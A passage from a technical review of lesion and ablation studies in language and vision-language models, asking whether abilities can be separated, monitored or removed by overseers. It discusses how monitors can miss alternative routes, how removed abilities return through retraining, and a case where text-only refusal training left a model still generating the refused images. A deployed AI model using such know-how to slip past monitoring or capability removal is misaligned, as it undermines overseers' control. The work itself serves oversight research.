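Neural networks remove several difficulties that neuropsychologists face with people. A researcher knows exactly what the damage was, can test the same network before and after it, and can apply different lesions to identical copies, so there is no need to assume, as with two patients, that they started out alike. The network also won't recover or learn new strategies unless someone retrains it. Plaut found that lesions of the same size can have quite different effects, so it helps that researchers can run thousands of them and report how often each pattern occurs instead of only the most striking cases.

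But a lesion may put the network into a state that never occurred in training. If a researcher sets a group of internal values to zero, later layers receive inputs they weren't trained to handle and may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. This probably explains why LLaVA scored zero when Serra and colleagues blocked its image tokens. It is a severe form of the problem Farah raised, because undamaged parts stop working normally.

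Gentler lesions can help. Yang and colleagues compared a vision-language model's naming errors with those of people with aphasia. They lesioned the model by multiplying selected weights by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and repeated each setting with 50 sets of noise values. They preferred noise to zeroing because it preserves more of the usual statistical pattern of the model's activity. But at the σ values they used, 1.1 to 2.0, about 18% to 31% of the altered weights would change sign, so the model could still end up in an unfamiliar state. Activation patching is safer in this respect, although the substituted values may not fit the rest of the input.

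A good control is to damage an equally large, randomly chosen part of the network, much as Zhang and colleagues did with random directions in Chameleon. If random damage has the same effect, the part being tested is probably not special.

### Dissociable, monitorable, removable

Even a well-controlled double dissociation shows only that some damage can separate two abilities. Overseers need more than that, because monitoring or removing an ability depends on how the network behaves across all the ways it might use that ability.

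| Property of an ability | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Dissociable from another | Some damage impairs it and spares the other, and different damage does the reverse |
| Monitorable | Activity at a known place reveals the ability whenever the network uses it, and seldom at other times |
| Removable | Damage eliminates it on every kind of input, leaves other abilities intact, and makes it hard to relearn |

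Plaut's network meets the first condition but not the second. Damage to the clean-up loop impairs the reading of concrete words most, but the loop is active for every word, so activity there doesn't show that the network is reading a concrete one. Similarly, a lesion might stop a speech model from imitating voices but spare its ordinary speech, even though the damaged part is active whenever the model speaks. A monitor could detect imitation from that part only if its activity differed between imitation and ordinary speech, and the lesion doesn't show that it does.

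A system can also perform a task by a route that a monitor doesn't watch. In one model of reading that Davies discusses, people can pronounce irregular words such as "pint" either through their meaning or directly from their letters. People differ in how much they rely on each route, which could explain why some patients with damaged knowledge of word meanings can't read irregular words correctly while others can. A monitor on one route would miss words read by the other. A drop in average scores after a lesion can't rule this out, because a few inputs may be processed by a different route from the rest.

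Finding a signal that accompanies an ability does not solve the problem either. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to it. The match probably came from differences between stages of the game. A monitor built on such a signal could pass its tests and then fail on a new game. Conversely, a place in a model can be useful to monitor even if damaging it has no effect, as with the end-of-image token in Janus.

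Showing that a lesion removes an ability is harder than showing a dissociation, because neuropsychologists count an ability as impaired long before it is gone. The patient who struggled with concrete words could still read 36% of them. If a lesion reduced a model's success at producing a forbidden kind of image by the same proportion, a persistent user would still get one. The lesion might also disable abilities that nobody tested. Removing a "Donkey Kong transistor" stops *Donkey Kong*, but Jonas and Kording tested only two other games, and the same transistor might be essential to many more.

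Optic aphasia shows another way to mistake impairment for removal. A patient who can't name objects by sight can still name them after picking them up, so someone who tested only naming by sight might wrongly conclude that the patient had lost the names. Likewise, a unified model that can no longer draw something from its name might still draw it from a description or an example picture. A model that can draw an image it can't describe has a similar gap.

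Finally, a network can recover an ability that damage seems to have eliminated. According to Bullinaria, researchers have known since the 1980s that damaged networks relearn quickly, because the remaining connections still hold much of what they learned. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can retrain it, so a test of removal has to include retraining. Researchers can compare how many examples the damaged model needs to relearn the ability with how many a similar model needs to learn it for the first time. If the damaged model needs far fewer, much of the ability was still there.

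## What happens when parts of language and vision-language models are disabled

Researchers have disabled neurons, layers and other parts of many language models, and of a few vision-language models, to see which abilities suffer. The clearest loss of a single ability comes from damaging the image-processing part of an adapter model, which can then still write but can't describe a photograph correctly. That part was a separate network before developers attached it to the language model. Damage inside the language model has mostly changed the mix of errors or broken everything at once, rather than removing a single ability.

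### Damage to the vision side and the language side

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, compared lesions in two adapter models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with about 7 billion parameters. They showed the models 300 photographs from each of ten categories, such as dogs and cups, and asked for a description of the object. They then gave every neuron a score:

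score = average of |∂L/∂a|^α · |a|

Here a is the neuron's activity, and ∂L/∂a measures how much a small change in that activity would alter the model's error. They set α to 0 for LLaVA, so the score depended only on a, and to 1 for InstructBLIP, so it also depended on ∂L/∂a. They disabled progressively more neurons, starting with those that scored highest, and tested the model on 100 new photographs per category.

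They measured CLIP score and perplexity. The CLIP score rates how well a description fits the photograph. The intact models scored about 30, while scores between 15 and 22 are no better than random pairings of photographs and descriptions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and it rises sharply when the model loses its command of language. The table shows how many neurons they had to disable, with ranges across the ten categories.

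| Part damaged | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 4 neurons | 1,000 to 14,400 neurons | No meaningful output |
| Connector | 61% to 97% of neurons | 0.3% to 1.6% of neurons | Descriptions don't fit the photograph |
| Vision encoder | 17% to 30% of neurons | 8% to 26% of neurons | Descriptions don't fit the photograph |

Disabling four neurons in LLaVA's language model raised perplexity from 2–3 to more than 10,000. The model then produced nothing, or repeated the same characters endlessly, even when the input was only text. The same four neurons had this effect in all ten categories, while disabling four random neurons made almost no difference. Damage to the vision side never raised perplexity more than about fivefold.

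Damage to the vision side impaired visual understanding and largely spared language, which is a single dissociation. The reverse, in which damage to the language side impairs language but spares vision, has not been shown. If a model can no longer write a sentence, its answers can't be used to test whether it still recognizes a dog.

Even the single dissociation depends on perplexity being a good measure of language, and Lu and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt that it is. In a second set of lesions, at a different point in LLaVA's language model, disabling five neurons caused collapse. Just before the collapse, the CLIP score had fallen from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed stable, much as it did after damage to the vision encoder, but the output already contained meaningless fragments. A lower CLIP score with stable perplexity can therefore indicate a loss of either visual information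 or coherent language.

The result is also weak evidence about how training organizes a network. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, which processes only images, so damaging it could hardly have harmed the model's grammar. Chameleon and Emu3 have no comparable encoder that extracts meaning from a picture before the backbone receives it. Damaging Emu3's image tokenizer could produce a similar dissociation, but this would only confirm that the developers had built the tokenizer separately.

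### Why a few neurons can break everything

Despite their influence, the four neurons are probably a poor place for an overseer to intervene. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few neurons in a transformer can have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Storing these values less precisely can ruin the model. A method that looks for highly active neurons tends to find these outliers, whatever ability the researchers are studying. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activity alone, so their four are probably outliers of this kind.

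Two of the four neurons are near the start of LLaVA's 32 layers and two are near the end. All four belong to the step that writes a layer's results into the residual stream, the running total that later layers use. If a very large value disappears early on, every later layer receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. The model then produces a bad token, which becomes part of the input for the next one, and the errors accumulate.

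An overseer cannot use these neurons to control a single capability. Disabling them to stop a model from drawing forbidden images would also stop it from answering a question about the weather. This would amount to switching the model off, which the operator could do more easily by other means. Monitoring the neurons would not help either, since the same ones matter for dogs, cups and plain text. They are like the 1,560 transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip whose removal stopped all three video games.

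InstructBLIP may not be more robust than LLaVA, even though it collapsed only after a thousand or more neurons were disabled and LLaVA collapsed after four. Lu and colleagues scored the neurons differently in the two models, and they acknowledge that their method finds a set large enough to cause collapse, not necessarily the smallest one. A different ranking might have found a much smaller set in InstructBLIP.

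### Neurons that respond to pictures or to words

A neuron that is active for only one modality would be a better candidate for a handle. Xu and colleagues found some in LLaVA-1.5 by sorting its neurons according to what activated them most strongly. They scaled each neuron's activity from 0 to 10 and examined its 50 strongest examples. An example counted as visual if more than four image tokens scored above 2 and no more than two text tokens scored above 3. A neuron was clearly visual if more than 80% of its examples were visual. They identified the other types in the same way.

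By this standard, 5.4% of the neurons were visual, 14.2% were text neurons and 5.5% responded to both. Another 5.7% responded weakly to everything, and the remaining 69% or so had no clear type. Visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and neurons that responded to both in the later ones. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns in another adapter model, InternVL 2.5.

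These labels are based only on the neurons' activity. Apart from a random sample, Xu and colleagues disabled only neurons that responded weakly to everything. Disabling these neurons, 14.6% of the total, reduced accuracy on questions about pictures from 65.6% to 58.9%, while disabling the same number at random reduced it to 54.3%. This shows neither kind of dissociation, because it compares two sets of disabled neurons on only one task. A proper test would disable the visual neurons and the text neurons in turn and measure both abilities each time.

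Earlier work suggests that such a test would have a modest effect. Lu and colleagues cite research in which altering neurons specialized for a particular subject, such as medical images or documents, only slightly changed performance on that subject. Other neurons presumably performed many of the same functions.

### How damaged language layers fail

Some researchers have borrowed tests from the study of aphasia, which record what kind of mistake someone makes as well as whether they make one. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA 1.6 a standard test in which a person names 175 pictures, each in one word. They used only the 158 pictures that the intact model named correctly. They added random noise to the weights of one language-model layer at a time, leaving the vision encoder and connector unchanged.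 They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of the layer's units disturbed and amount of noise, and ran each one 50 times.

A trained classifier sorted the answers into seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, these include the correct word, a word related in meaning ("moth"), a word that sounds similar ("buttercup"), and an invented word ("flitterfly"). Yang and colleagues then compared the model's mix of answers with the answers of 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke. They used the normal variation between two sittings of the test by the same person to decide what counted as a match.

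Some damaged version of LLaVA matched at least six of the seven categories for 97.8% of these people, and all seven for 79.5%. These figures are less impressive given that Yang and colleagues chose the best match for each person from 200,000 runs. When they instead took the median result across the 50 runs of the chosen setting, 55.8% of people had a match in at least six categories.

They also tested how much of the success came from chance. For 34.9% of people, at least one of five randomly chosen settings matched in at least six categories. The figure was 25.8% for five artificial profiles in which each category varied as it did in the model but independently of the others. So LLaVA's errors occur in combinations somewhat like those of patients, but the large number of attempts explains much of the headline figure.

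A second control tests more directly whether LLaVA has a language module. Yang and colleagues added noise only to the units that responded most distinctively during the naming task, which they called language units. The share of people with a good match fell by 1.08 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. If these units were a language module, damaging them should have reproduced the patients' errors better than damaging units chosen at random. The close match with aphasia is therefore weak evidence that the model has such a module.

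The experiment shows neither a single nor a double dissociation, because it includes only one task. Yang and colleagues did not test other tasks, such as whether the damaged model could still sort the same pictures without naming them. LLaVA may have been unable to interpret the pictures even though its encoder was intact, because image vectors pass through the same damaged layer as words. A wrong name could therefore come from failing to find the word or from misinterpreting the object.

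### Attention damage and feed-forward damage

Where the damage occurs affects the kind of error. In LLaVA, noise in the earliest layers mostly prevented a usable answer, noise in the middle and upper layers produced more errors of meaning, and heavy noise in the last layers produced invented words. Average accuracy was 20.2% after noise in the first layer and 71.9% after noise in the last.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared types of component as well as layers. They studied five text-only models with about 1 billion parameters each. In each lesion, they zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one attention or feed-forward matrix in a single layer. The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 outputs, which the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash checked for 21 symptoms, such as repetition, missing function words and unclear meaning.

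Feed-forward damage caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs, and attention damage in 56.8%. Feed-forward damage made the model's meaning unclear 2.2 percentage points more often than attention damage did, and led it off topic 1.6 points more often. Roll and colleagues report that attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and to the sound structure of words. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of symptom rates was 3.73 percentage points, and it rose to 8.05 when the researchers zeroed an entire matrix.

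These differences are reliable but small. In the six largest that Roll and colleagues list, the symptom was more common after feed-forward damage, and together these six account for nearly all of the 3.73 points. On these averages, then, no symptom can have been as much as one point more common after attention damage. Both kinds of damage caused much the same symptoms in slightly different proportions, so this is not a double dissociation.

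Zeroing weights can put a model in an unnatural state, but Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced weights with their average values. The contrast between attention and feed-forward damage also appeared with a different scoring model, but the scores for individual symptoms differed. The overall contrast is therefore better supported than any single figure.

The amount of damage does not reliably predict its effect. In a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, while damaging four neurons was enough to ruin LLaVA. Roll and colleagues had to damage several layers at once before the contrast between the two parts reappeared. An overseer who disabled one component and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the model did not use it.

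Roll and colleagues were also more skeptical than Yang and colleagues about the resemblance to aphasia. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs but in only 10.9% of a comparison set of 6,000 human responses, most of them from people with aphasia. Unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% of the models' outputs and 45.2% of the human responses. The two studies are compatible because Yang and colleagues searched for the one lesion that best fitted each person on a narrow task, while Roll and colleagues compared typical lesions with typical patients across several tasks.

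### Lesions chosen for a particular deficit

Neuropsychologists traditionally contrast Broca's aphasia with Wernicke's aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar but usually make sense, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often say little that is meaningful. If two damaged copies of a model differed in the same way, that would suggest a double dissociation between grammar and meaning.

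Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, damaged parts of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and tested its language abilities. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of a single larger one, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The researchers damaged each expert in turn by overwriting its weights with random numbers. They tested how well the model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and judge how similar two sentences were in meaning. They then damaged larger and larger groups of the experts that mattered most for each test.

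Damaging the grammar experts and the meaning experts reportedly produced distinct impairments, which resembled Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia respectively. With two lesions and two tests, this design can reveal a double dissociation, but the resemblance to aphasia isn't enough to establish one, because one lesion must do more harm on the first test and the other must do more harm on the second.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues kept the damaged experts frozen and retrained the healthy ones on everyday conversations, which restored much of the lost ability. This is encouraging as a model of rehabilitation, but it suggests that disabling experts may not permanently remove a capability if the model can be retrained.

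In a follow-up, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared OLMoE with OLMo, a similar model without experts. They trained copies of each model on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and identified which components contributed most to learning each style. They then damaged these components in the original models, up to 2% of the total (about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts), and scored each damaged model out of 100 on a text version of a clinical aphasia test.

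Damaging the chosen components lowered the scores more than equally extensive random damage. In OLMo, the two kinds of targeted damage soon had almost the same effect. In OLMoE, their effects remained more distinct, and the lesions linked to Wernicke's aphasia lowered the score faster. Wang and colleagues conclude that language functions are easier to separate in a mixture-of-experts model.

The scores show neither a single nor a double dissociation. The total combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, and both kinds of damage lowered it. A faster fall in the total could mean only that one group of experts matters more to all four abilities. Showing that one lesion harmed comprehension while another harmed speech would require separate results for each ability. The best evidence of different deficits is a set of sample replies to the question "How are you today?",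 which is too little to establish a pattern.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers trained a classifier to tell Broca-like and Wernicke-like speech from healthy speech and machine gibberish. They then searched 11 language models for sets of attention heads whose removal would make the model retell the story of Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, in the chosen style. Removing 101 heads from Llama-2-13B reduced its fluent story to a broken phrase, although the model still answered that it knew the story.

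The search produced Broca-like answers in 15 of 22 cases and Wernicke-like answers in 17. For the same model and task, the two lesions typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller one, three times as many as expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. From the counts alone, the researchers could have reported many double dissociations.

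The chosen deficit did not carry over to new questions. Lesions that had produced Broca-like or Wernicke-like speech on one task produced the same type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. They still damaged language in general. The models typically got 4 of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 before the damage. This is evidence against a double dissociation. The search had found ways to spoil one answer in a particular style, but it had not found separate parts for grammar and meaning.

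The same thing could happen to an overseer who looks for components to disable so that a model can't produce a forbidden image. If the overseer tests only a few prompts, disabling the components they find may spoil the images from those prompts but leave the model able to produce the forbidden image from others.

Adding a direction to the model's internal vectors produced the intended type of aphasia more often than removing heads did. For each type, the researchers subtracted the model's average vector for healthy transcripts from its average for patients' transcripts, then added the difference while the model wrote. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 when heads were removed from the same models. But the directions for the two types were very similar, with typical cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.90, so most of what they changed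 was common to both types and only a small part distinguished them.

### Keeping one task and disabling the rest

Hanna and colleagues asked how little of a model is enough for a task, rather than what a model loses when a part is missing. They wanted to know whether language models handle the form of language, such as grammar, separately from its use in recalling facts or reasoning. In people, brain areas that respond to language seem largely distinct from those used for reasoning.

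They studied ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one grammar task, the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". The researchers also ran the model on an altered version, "The key on the cabinet", and saved its internal values. They then returned to the original sentence and replaced the values on most of the network's internal connections with the saved ones. The connections they left alone form a circuit. They measured how much of the model's ability the circuit preserved:

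F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the intact model's performance, m_C is its performance when only the circuit is left unaltered, and m_0 is its performance when all the values come from the altered sentence. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model. For each task, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with F of at least 0.85. On average, these circuits contained between about 0.7% and 3% of the connections.

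Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for different grammar tasks overlapped little with each other, and only slightly more than they did with circuits for other kinds of task. This is evidence against a single grammar module, which should produce heavy overlap among the grammar circuits and little with the rest. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of grammar and word-form tasks, and 0.11 for pairs that mixed these with factual or reasoning tasks. Most of the shared connections were between feed-forward components, which appeared in every circuit and throughout the depth of the models.

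A second comparison gave more support to a division between form and use. When the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task, median F was 0.11 between two tasks about form and 0.14 between two about use, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a task about form and one about use. The tasks about form also grouped together, more clearly when circuits were built from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections. Even so, a circuit for one grammar task usually preserved only about a tenth of the model's ability on another.

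These comparisons are partial evidence that the two kinds of task use different mechanisms. They don't establish a double dissociation, because they measure what each circuit can do rather than what a model loses without it. The pattern also suggests that it would be hard to remove a whole ability on its own. Disabling the shared feed-forward components would harm every task, while disabling the rest of one circuit might stop only a narrow version of an ability. For example, a model could lose the circuit that handles phrases like "The keys on the cabinet" and still handle many other points of grammar.

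### Lesions in unified models

The multimodal lesion studies all used adapter models, so they can't show whether vision and language become separable when one network learns both from the start. A search found no studies that disabled neurons, layers or experts in a native unified model. The closest experiments blocked attention to Chameleon's end-of-image token or removed a single direction from its vectors, and neither identified a component that handles one ability.

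Retraining is a rough substitute for a lesion. In *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026), researchers trained Harmon, a small unified model, further on image understanding alone. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether generated pictures match their prompts, fell from 71.37 to 0.30. When they added an image-generation task to the same training, the model generated images well again but did not get better at understanding them. Understanding images therefore seems not to have depended on the ability to generate them, so this is probably a single dissociation.

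That result doesn't show that Harmon had a separate part for drawing, or that the further training erased what it had learned. It may only have broken the last steps that turn internal vectors into a picture. A relearning test could help settle this. The loss also affected all drawing, harmful or not.

The edits Qiu and colleagues used to insert new concepts into unified models can't replace lesions either, because they show where new information can affect a drawing, not which layers the model can do without. In Janus-Pro, an edit at layer 2 of 24 reached 93% of the score from direct training in drawing, while the layer-7 edit in BAGEL reached about 80%. Both models also began as finished language models, so they leave the same gap as LLaVA.

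To fill that gap, researchers would need to measure how well a model such as Emu3 writes, describes images and draws before and after each lesion. They would also need random lesions for comparison, and test prompts that they had not used to choose the lesions. A double dissociation between drawing and description would be evidence that the network had formed separable parts without anyone designing them. If every effective lesion harmed all three abilities, removing just one ability would probably require training the model to keep them separate.

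## Whether a model can describe what it can draw

Researchers can also look for a division between drawing and description without damaging a model, by teaching it something only through pictures and then asking about it in words. In *Modal Aphasia*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Michael Aerni and colleagues at ETH Zurich report that unified models often draw such things accurately but describe them wrongly. This failure, which they call modal aphasia, suggests that overseers who only question a model in words may underestimate what it can draw.

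### Nine film posters

Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations without web search, to describe them. Claude Opus 4.1 compared the results with the originals, wrote a checklist for each poster and graded both versions against it. The researchers repeated the grading three times and checked it by hand. On average, the pictures had errors on about 6% of the checklist items and the descriptions on about 45%.

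The poster for the second Harry Potter film shows Harry holding a sword. ChatGPT-5 drew a close copy of it, but when it described the poster, it said Harry held a lit wand and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which appear on the original.

The grading method exaggerates the gap somewhat. Some checklist items covered things that should be absent, such as Snape, and were based on mistakes the grader had already found in the pictures and descriptions. In one round of grading, the descriptions failed 20 of these 21 items and the pictures failed none, but the method made that result likely. Without those items, the descriptions still got 43 of 122 wrong (35%) and the pictures 6 (5%). Of the 43, 19 were omissions, which may only mean that the description was brief. Excluding omissions from both leaves 24 wrong details in the descriptions and 3 in the pictures, which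 is still a large difference.

The test can't show how common the problem is. Aerni and colleagues chose posters that people often see but rarely describe in detail, and when ChatGPT-5 produced several pictures, they kept the most accurate one. They left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4, which couldn't reproduce the posters at all. OpenAI hasn't disclosed ChatGPT-5's design, and the researchers acknowledge that it may call a separate model to generate images.

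### Invented faces and made-up words

Aerni and colleagues therefore ran controlled experiments on two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They created 600 portraits of invented people, one for every combination of four eye colors, six hair colors, five hairstyles and five accessories, and gave each person a name. They trained the models to draw each portrait from the name alone, then asked multiple-choice questions such as what color a named person's eyes were. The models drew these features accurately, but they were only about a third as accurate when answering in words, barely above the 20% they would have scored by guessing.

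A model could pass the drawing test by memorizing whole portraits. To rule this out, the researchers made 840 abstract images, each with a shape in one corner of a patterned background. They invented a word for every color, pattern, position and shape, and trained the models on 80% of the combinations. Both models could then draw most of the combinations they had never seen, so they had learned how each word should affect a picture. But they did poorly when asked what the words meant. Janus-Pro drew the shape in the correct corner about 97% of the time, but when asked to name the corner, it was right less often than the 25% expected from guessing. It named the shape correctly 23% of the time, slightly better than the 14% expected from guessing.

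In both experiments, the researchers trained only the shared backbone and froze everything else, including the image encoders and decoders, so the new knowledge must have been in the network that also generates the answers. In BAGEL, a similar gap might arise because separate parameters generate images and text, but that can't explain the gap in Janus-Pro or Harmon. Sharing parameters evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it has learned in every kind of output.

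Harmon's results are less reliable because the model is weak at text in general. Aerni and colleagues discarded answers they couldn't interpret, which probably made it look better than it was. They also gave Harmon a written description of each face instead of the name, with the key words in German so that it couldn't copy them. It then scored well above chance, so poor language skills explain only part of its failure.

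### What questions in words can miss

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has memorized a private person's face. The auditor asks for a description, gets a wrong one and concludes that the model hasn't learned the face, although it would draw an accurate portrait if asked. This can happen even if the model isn't hiding anything. Safety training in text can also miss what a model can draw. In a small case study, Aerni and colleagues trained Janus-Pro in text to refuse requests for one kind of image, but it could still generate such images.

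The auditor can avoid the mistake with any design by asking for a picture and inspecting it. Testing the image generator separately is an obvious step with a pipeline, but with a unified model it is easier to assume that a conversation covers everything the model has learned.

### Whether merging caused the gap

The study had no control group of systems with separate components, so it can't show that merging caused the gap. Such systems would probably do no better. If developers trained only the image generator on the 600 portraits, the language model would learn nothing about them and would have to guess. Aerni and colleagues say the gap would be unsurprising in systems assembled from separately trained parts. Their result shows only that merging did not connect what the model can draw with what it can describe.

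A study of a model that can't draw provides a partial control, showing that a similar gap can arise without image generation. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3, which accepts images but outputs only text, to name 100 invented people from either photographs or written descriptions. They then tested it on the other kind of input. Some knowledge carried over, but the model consistently did better on the kind of input it had trained on. Larger versions learned more but didn't carry over a greater share of it. Adding image-caption pairs that closely resembled the training data narrowed the gap, but adding ordinary captioned photographs didn't.

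*Modal Aphasia* also compares the failure to optic aphasia, but its experiments tested only one direction, so they don't show a double dissociation. Other researchers found the reverse failure in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* They taught models facts about invented characters in text, such as a favorite fruit, and then asked for a picture that depended on the fact. Janus-Pro succeeded only 4% of the time and BAGEL 6%.

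Editing facts a model has already learned has a similar result. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, changed models' parameters so that the models would write, for example, that apples are blue. In BLIP3o-4B, the editing method that worked best on images changed 76% of the text answers but only 18.5% of the pictures. A developer who corrected or removed a fact this way and tested the model only in text could miss that it still draws the old version.

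In the studies of Janus-Pro, the model could draw what it had learned from pictures but not answer questions about it, and could answer questions about what it had learned from text but not draw it. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, but the researchers produced it by training the model differently, not by damaging different parts. A network with no separate parts could show the same pattern if it learned to give the kind of answer that each kind of training required.

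### Facts learned in one direction

Language models have a comparable problem even with text alone. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented statements that identified people by their work, such as the composer of a fictional piece. The model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

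Aerni and colleagues consider modal aphasia a different failure with a similar cause. Web pages often show a film's title beside its poster but seldom beside a detailed description of it, so training gives the model much more practice at producing the picture than the description. The parallel isn't exact, because in the experiment with faces the name came first in both training and testing, and only the form of the answer changed. To answer in words, the model would have had to combine two things it had learned separately, how the named person looks and which words describe that appearance.

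If this explanation is right, merging modalities is not the main cause, because GPT-3 had only one modality. A single network also may not store a fact in a single place. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse by hiding words and making the model fill them in. These methods worked only if training sometimes hid the entity that the reversed question asks for. Otherwise, accuracy fell to zero, from as high as 100% on the simplest test. The model's internal vectors for a fact and its reverse also remained far apart, as if it had stored two separate entries, though the analysis would miss more complicated links between them.

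Separate entries would make knowledge harder to remove, because deleting one could leave the other. Wen and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma 3. When they tried to make the model forget people's names using only one input modality, it forgot less in tests that used the other.

Training a model to draw and understand images together doesn't necessarily enable it to describe what it can draw. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, describes a test using computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed one concept, such as yellow, from either the drawing examples or the understanding examples. Models that had learned a color or shape only by drawing it answered questions about it no better than models that had never encountered it. Similarly, learning a color or shape only from understanding examples didn't help models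 draw it. Understanding examples did help models draw size, number and spatial relations, but drawing examples helped with understanding only for number, and only slightly.

Even so, when the researchers later added the missing color or shape to the understanding examples, models that had already drawn it learned to answer questions about it faster. So if a model can't answer questions about a concept, an auditor can't conclude that it has learned nothing relevant. These models used separate feed-forward parameters for text and images, though, and a fully shared network might behave differently.

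### Newer models

*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication. Li, Hong and colleagues invented 350 facts, including the numbers on players' jerseys, the shapes of badges and the titles of books. The written prompts named the player or badge, but only the training pictures showed the answer. To test BAGEL and two newer models, GLM-Omni and SenseNova-U1, they asked about each item in words and separately had the models draw it.

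The researchers then tried to connect the two abilities. For half of the facts, they added written questions and answers to the training data, along with examples in which the model draws the item, looks at the picture and answers. They tested the models on the other half, whose answers had never appeared in words during training.

| Model | Correct in pictures | Correct in words | Correct in words after connected training | Correct when drawing first, after connected training |
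|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31% | 9% | 17% | 21% |
| GLM-Omni | 54% | 15% | 27% | 41% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61% | 20% | 29% | 35% |

Before the connected training, only SenseNova-U1 scored above chance in words, where guessing would score about 16%. It drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never gave it in words. A mismatch between an image encoder and the backbone can't be the cause of this gap, because SenseNova-U1 has no separate image encoder. It did show some transfer on other facts, correctly answering 68% of questions about which of two countries was larger, where guessing would score 50%.

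BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 never drew the right arrangement of stripes on the invented flags, so they may not have learned those facts, and their wrong answers in words about the stripes may not be modal aphasia. But even after the connected training, the models got right fewer than half of the questions about items they had drawn correctly.

The gap in open models is therefore well supported. There is less evidence on commercial systems, and it is older. The poster test dates from August 2025, and a search of research papers found no repeat of it on a commercial model released in 2026.

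### Letting a model draw before it answers

Aerni and colleagues suggest letting models draw as part of their reasoning, an idea they take from *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025). A model that can't describe a poster from memory could draw it and then describe the drawing. The reversal curse gives some reason to expect this to work, because language models can easily reverse a fact when the statement is in their context.

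When the researchers told ChatGPT-5 to visualize each poster before describing it, the descriptions still contained far more errors than the pictures. But ChatGPT-5 couldn't generate an image while reasoning, so this wasn't a real test of the proposal.

Li and colleagues' last column is a better test and gives the idea limited support. Drawing first raised accuracy in all three models. The clearest gain was on jersey numbers, where scores rose from zero to 4% for BAGEL, 20% for SenseNova-U1 and 36% for GLM-Omni. But the models had already trained on examples of drawing and then answering, and most answers were still wrong.

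Training a model to use the images it generates while reasoning may be essential. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) reports that forcing a unified model to generate an image partway through its reasoning gave no advantage over reasoning in text. With the image, the model scored the same on one visual benchmark but lower on a second (27.2, compared with 29.0 for text) and on a set of spatial questions (41.2, compared with 47.4). The paper concludes that a model must learn to use an intermediate picture as well as produce one.

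### Whether overseers could read the drawings

Intermediate pictures would give overseers something new to inspect inside a merged network. If a user asked a model to replace a coffee cup with a bottle of wine, a rough sketch could show the planned change before the model drew the final picture. A person could understand the sketch without a tool for translating vectors, and an ordinary image filter could check it. The sketch might also reveal something that the model's written reasoning got wrong, as with the Harry Potter poster.

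The sketch is useful evidence only if it affects what the model does next. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) proposes that a cropped image used in a model's reasoning must influence the answer and contain enough information to support it. Both conditions would also suit drawings.

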